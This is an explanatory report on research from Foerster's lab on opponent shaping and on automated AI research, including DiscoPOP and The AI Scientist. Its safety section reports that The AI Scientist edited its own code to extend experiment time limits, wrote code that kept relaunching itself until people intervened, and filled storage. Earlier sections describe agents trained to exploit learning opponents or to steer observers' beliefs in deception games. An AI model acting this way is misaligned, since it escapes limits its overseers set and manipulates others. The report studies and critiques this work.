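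Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as the one in their method, Advantage Alignment, except for a scaling factor. They also showed that LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages, under a restrictive assumption about how the opponent's policy is parameterized. Advantage Alignment is therefore partly a theory of why the earlier methods worked.

Advantage Alignment also works with more than two players. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an exploiter baseline gets 1, and the next best method scored 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

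The formula includes the opponent's advantage, so the agent needs to know or estimate what the opponent values. In tests on a negotiation game, the team made both sides' normally private values public, because their method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over the standard one. Real negotiators often hide their values, and M-FOS doesn't need to know them.

The Mila group has since applied the method to climate finance. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* uses InvestESG, a simulator in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. With the simulator's original settings, selfish agents did about as well as any others, so there was no dilemma. The researchers created one by making spending on climate risk 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment agents then reached the same final level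 of climate risk as standard learners, while spending less on mitigation and producing more total wealth. This shows the method can handle a fairly complex economic simulation, but it's weak evidence about real investment policy.

The same researchers found that some of the cooperation may come from errors in the agents' reward estimates during training. Agents that are improving tend to underestimate their future rewards, so their past advantages look positive on average. Early in training, the extra term therefore favours helping everyone, much as if the agents were maximizing their combined reward. The effect fades as the estimates become more accurate, but by then it may have steered the agents away from mutual defection.

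### Shaping language models and beliefs

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi at UCL brought opponent shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They adapted the approach of M-FOS and Shaper to two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters. Each copy received the rules and the last pair of moves, then chose its next move by producing a single token. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome, which served as its memory.

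The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode, and the shaper only after every five episodes. These are the average scores per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
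| Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperation bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, but the shaper trained it to accept almost nothing. An ordinary learner with the same running count didn't achieve this, so the count alone can't explain the result.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Pairs without a shaper usually hunted hares, while the shaper reliably got both players to hunt the stag. The shaper helped its opponent only in games where mutual cooperation was also best for itself.

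These experiments were much simpler than real-world negotiations between AI agents. The researchers tested one small model in games with two moves, and the agents couldn't talk. The exploitation also depends on the target learning from its encounters with the shaper. A model with fixed weights couldn't be trained this way, though it could still adapt within a conversation.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, shaped what opponents believe rather than what they learn. They studied games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which a team of spies tries to sabotage missions without being identified. Their agent estimates the probability that each observer assigns to it having each role. It uses Bayes' rule to predict how its actions will change those beliefs over several steps, and adjusts its policy towards beliefs that lead to higher rewards.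 The mathematics resembles LOLA's, with the observer's beliefs replacing the opponent's parameters. This stretches the original idea of opponent shaping, since an observer can change its beliefs about the agent without changing its own policy.

In Avalon, the method won 55.7% of games when it modelled each observer separately, compared with 34.3% for standard reinforcement learning. The results were less convincing in Rescue-the-General, another hidden-role game. Looking three steps ahead raised the win rate from 10.1% to 20.5%, but with a standard error of 13.8 points, and looking five steps ahead lowered it to 6.6%. The Purdue team tested only against opponents that had trained alongside the agent, and left out LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment because it judged that they needed too much computation. The results therefore don't show that shaping beliefs works better than these older methods,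 or that it would work against opponents the agent hadn't trained with.

### Uptake in cooperative AI

Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). That December, Adrian Hutter, a Google researcher, posted the first version of a paper that applied LOLA and SOS to the older question of whether agents that see each other's decision-making can cooperate even if they play only once.

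In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) let each agent predict how the other would play against it. To stop them predicting each other forever, he made each agent ignore its prediction at least one time in a thousand. Naive learners ended up defecting. Even when Hutter started them close to a cooperative strategy, their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Pairs of LOLA or SOS agents averaged close to 30, the reward for mutual cooperation, compared with 10 for mutual defection.

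Chicken was much harder. An agent that looked further ahead could often force its opponent to swerve, but when both agents used a large look-ahead with the original approximate updates, they could crash. This happened even with SOS, which Letcher's team had designed to prevent such arrogance.

Hutter also considered how designers choose between algorithms. In the Tandem game, two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent. Designers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose an algorithm, with LOLA as the equivalent of defecting. A safer shaping method may not catch on unless developers can agree to use it.

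Concern about interacting AI systems has also reached a government safety body. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation organized *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) after early discussions with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Some of its case studies came from a 2023 hackathon. The discussions do not show that the institute had taken up opponent shaping.

The researchers at Mila, UCL and Purdue developed new methods from earlier work on shaping, while Hutter used the existing LOLA and SOS methods to study a new problem. None of them reported using opponent shaping in a deployed system. The climate-finance work came closest, but its agents were tested only in a modified simulator.

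## How did members of the lab come to automate AI research?

Members of FLAIR started with a narrower problem, the search for better learning algorithms. In 2022 they used simulated evolution to improve one formula inside a standard algorithm. By 2024 they were using language models to propose the formulas, and soon afterwards to plan, run and write up whole studies. Chris Lu was a joint first author of the main papers and Foerster co-wrote all of them, but Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, did much of the later work.

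### Discovered Policy Optimisation

Reinforcement-learning algorithms make actions with a positive advantage, *A*, more likely, but large changes to the policy are risky because the agent measured those advantages under its old policy. PPO limits the change by tracking *r*, the action's new probability divided by its old one. Once *r* is a set distance above 1 for a positive *A*, or below 1 for a negative *A*, PPO stops adjusting the policy to move *r* further.

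Earlier in 2022, Jakub Kuba, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Foerster had shown that PPO belongs to an infinite family of algorithms. Each one maximizes the average of

r · A − f(r, A)

where *f*, the drift function, is a penalty for changing the policy. Suppose *f* is never negative, and both *f* and its slope are zero when *r* = 1. Then every exact update leaves the policy at least as good as before, and the policy converges to the best possible one.

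Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched this family for a better *f*. They represented it as a small neural network that started close to PPO's penalty and met the conditions by design. The search used evolution strategies:

1. Make 32 versions of the network by adding random noise to its weights.
2. With each version, train a new agent from scratch to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.
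3. Measure how well each agent performs at the end of its training.
4. Shift the network's weights towards the noise that produced better agents, and repeat.

M-FOS had already used meta-learning in a similar way, with each trial consisting of a whole learning run. The search here ran for 672 generations, with about 21,500 training runs in total, and took two days on four GPUs.

The learned penalty differed from PPO's in two main ways. When a bad action has become much less likely, PPO leaves it there, but the new rule pushes it back up a little, so the agent keeps trying it now and then. With good actions, the new rule slows down gradually and stops chasing extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors. Both features keep the agent exploring. The team condensed them into a formula that takes two lines of code:

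f(r, A) = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6)) if A < 0

For an action with an advantage of −1, the sign of the slope of *r* · *A* − *f* determines whether the rule makes the action more or less likely. At *r* = 0.8 the slope is about −0.84, so the rule keeps making the action less likely. At *r* = 0.5 it is about +0.34, so the rule makes the action more likely again.

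Both the network and the formula beat PPO in most of the robot simulations the team tried, even though the search had used only one simulation, Ant, and the team kept the settings chosen for PPO. The team also tested both on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

People still did much of the work. They chose the family of algorithms and found the formula by studying plots of the network's behaviour. When the team used 350 specialized processors to search from scratch instead of starting from PPO, the result was much worse. They also warned that their rule might be fitted to coding details of the PPO implementation they had built on.

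### Why cheap training mattered

Each trial in a search like this is a complete training run, so training speed determines what a university lab can attempt. Usually, the agent's neural network runs on a GPU and the simulated environment runs on a CPU, with data passing between them at every step. Lu's software library PureJaxRL runs both on the GPU, which removes the transfers and lets one GPU train many agents at once. The 2022 search had used the same approach, with a physics simulator built to run on GPUs.

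Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, that academic labs could now run experiments about 1,000 times faster, and that a few GPUs were enough for questions that once needed a data centre.

The lab went on to search for more flexible rules, such as those in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), which change as training progresses. But evolution was still adjusting the weights of a network that people had designed, and someone then had to work out what the network was doing. A language model can instead write the rule directly as code.

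### DiscoPOP

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has preferred one to the other. Let ρ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

ρ = log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

π is the probability that the model gives to an answer now, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. A common method, direct preference optimization, minimizes the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a scaling factor.

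In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues from Sakana AI, FLAIR and the University of Cambridge used GPT-4 to look for a better loss function. They prompted GPT-4 with several known loss functions, written as code, and their scores, and GPT-4 wrote a new one. If the code failed a basic check, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. Once the code passed, the team's program used the new loss function to train a model with seven billion parameters, scored that model on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and added the score to the prompt for the next attempt.

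After about 100 losses, the team picked out one that they named DiscoPOP:

(1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ)

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ / 0.05))

It blends the usual loss with an exponential one, and *w* shifts the weight to the exponential part as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. The shift is so abrupt that it puts a bump in the curve, with the loss rising from about 0.79 at βρ = −0.1 to 0.85 at 0 and 0.87 at +0.1. Training starts at 0, so the loss at first pushes the model slightly towards the *rejected* answer. This surprised the team, who could only suggest that it might help by adding randomness or changing the order in which the model learns.

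| Test | DiscoPOP | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.92 | 7.89 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Summaries, wins against human-preferred summaries | 87.6% | 88.3% |

These gains are small, and each AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of about one point. The team chose DiscoPOP partly because it did well on the later tests, so those tests aren't an independent check. The loss with the best MT-Bench score, 7.98, won only 10.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. It was hard to train models with DiscoPOP at all when β was far from 0.05, the only value used in the search.

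The search method was the more important result. GPT-4 could write any formula, so nobody had to define the range of possible answers in advance. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) still used the older approach of searching over functions with adjustable parameters. Its researchers ran the search on simulated robots, then transferred the result to language models.

### The AI Scientist

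In the DiscoPOP project, people still chose the problem and wrote the paper. Two months later, in *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) had language models do those jobs too. Chris Lu was joint first author with Cong Lu of the University of British Columbia and Robert Lange of Sakana AI. Foerster was joint senior author with Jeff Clune, also of British Columbia, and David Ha of Sakana AI.

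The system works as follows:

1. People supply a small working experiment. A language model suggests ways to extend it, rates its own ideas, and drops any that look too similar to papers it finds in an online database.
2. A coding assistant called Aider changes the code and runs up to five rounds of experiments, taking notes after each. If a run fails, it gets the error message and up to four more attempts.
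3. Aider writes the paper section by section from the notes and plots, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references.
4. An automated reviewer built on GPT-4o scores the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Each paper cost about $10 to $15 to produce. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four models tested, turned 51 ideas about diffusion models (a technique best known for generating images) into 38 papers. The reviewer gave them an average score of 3.8, while accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

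The team checked the automated reviewer against the real decisions on 500 conference papers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an experiment at another conference and 50% for guessing. But it accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Matching human reviewers is also a weak test, because the scores that two of them gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14.

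The team reported that one paper they studied closely described a worse result as a "3.3% improvement" and named hardware the system hadn't used. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works, and advised people to treat its papers as hints.

### A workshop paper and the critics

A later version writes its own starting code, tries many variants of an experiment in parallel and builds on the most promising ones. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both versions.

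With the organizers' permission, the team submitted three of the new system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three.

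That workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People had also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues pointed out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with many others, at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to find the good ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for reporting human intervention separately, so that readers can see how much human work went into a result.

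Outsiders found more serious problems with the first version. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. It labelled all 12 of its ideas as novel, including well-known techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Another was supposed to compare four settings but used only one. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and leftover placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here" was common. The automated reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

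Beel and colleagues used one small dataset, one template and a 2024 model, so their failure rates may not apply elsewhere. They were also impressed that, by their estimate, each paper required only about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work.

Another concern is originality. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it. This figure covers AI-generated research in general, not just The AI Scientist. Sakana's team has responded to complaints about uncited overlaps by arguing that many are omissions human authors also commonly make. This is a reasonable defence of a missing citation, but it is weak when a document's method matches an earlier one step by step.

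Clune told Scientific American that he expected "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term, but that AI systems would eventually be far better at science than people.

### Automated research since 2024

The 2024 systems used models that are now long out of date. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well current AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models had the same time and computing budgets, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments.

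At least two researchers attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best human attempt was the baseline for the models. This is a harder test than the one in 2024, when an automated reviewer scored The AI Scientist's papers.

However, the tasks came with a problem already set, and judging which projects are worth doing is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people.

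In September 2024, a month before Lu moved to OpenAI, Foerster returned to Meta part-time to help build a team working on multi-agent approaches to general intelligence. He told Cashin-Garbutt that most revolutions come from "closing the loop", as when engineers use computer chips to design better computers, and he expected AI to do part of the research that improves AI.

*Hyperagents* (2026), which Foerster co-wrote with colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, takes this idea further. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system from Clune's group in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. In such systems, one part does the task and another produces improved versions, but the improvement process stays largely fixed. A hyperagent combines both parts in a single program that it can edit, so it can also change how it makes future changes. In Discovered Policy Optimisation and DiscoPOP,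 by contrast, people wrote the search procedure and it never changed. BOLD's plans for AI "co-scientists" continue this interest in automating research while keeping people involved.

### Safety and openness

Lu and colleagues reported that when experiments ran past their time limit, the first version of The AI Scientist sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone had to step in. In another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The team recommended running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access.

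They also worried that a flood of generated papers could overwhelm peer review, so they wanted authors to label papers and reviews written largely by AI. They warned that a system with access to automated biology labs could create a dangerous virus without its overseer intending it, and that one that writes software could produce malware. They still released the code, but called on researchers to make aligning such systems an immediate priority.

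Foerster defended this kind of openness in his interview with Cashin-Garbutt, five months after the release. He said his lab's algorithms could solve only the tasks he and his colleagues trained them on, and didn't raise the same concerns as powerful generative systems. He accepted that someone could still use them for harm, but he argued for publishing everything so that people working on defences can see what attackers see and many scientists can look for problems. He called this "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term". He also disliked that power was building up in companies that keep their models closed.

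His point about narrow algorithms doesn't apply to The AI Scientist, which runs on general-purpose language models and chooses its own experiments. But the system's history supports part of his case. Beel's team found its faults because they could download it, run it and read the code. If Sakana AI had kept it closed, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on the company's own account.

But publication also helps attackers, and nobody can undo it. Openness favours defenders when they can fix a weakness quickly, as they often can in software. It helps them much less against a new virus, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time.

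Openness could also speed up AI self-improvement. The DiscoPOP team called their work a small step towards language models that improve their own code, and warned that this could lead to unintended behaviour. Every developer can use a published method, but those with the most computing power gain the most, including the closed companies Foerster worries about. Faster progress would also leave outside scientists less time to do the checking his argument depends on.

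Foerster could reply that these systems ran on models that companies already sold, so a capable group could have rebuilt them without the published code. That's plausible for the 2024 AI Scientist, which mostly connected existing tools, but less convincing for a new method of self-improvement, where the idea may be the hard part.
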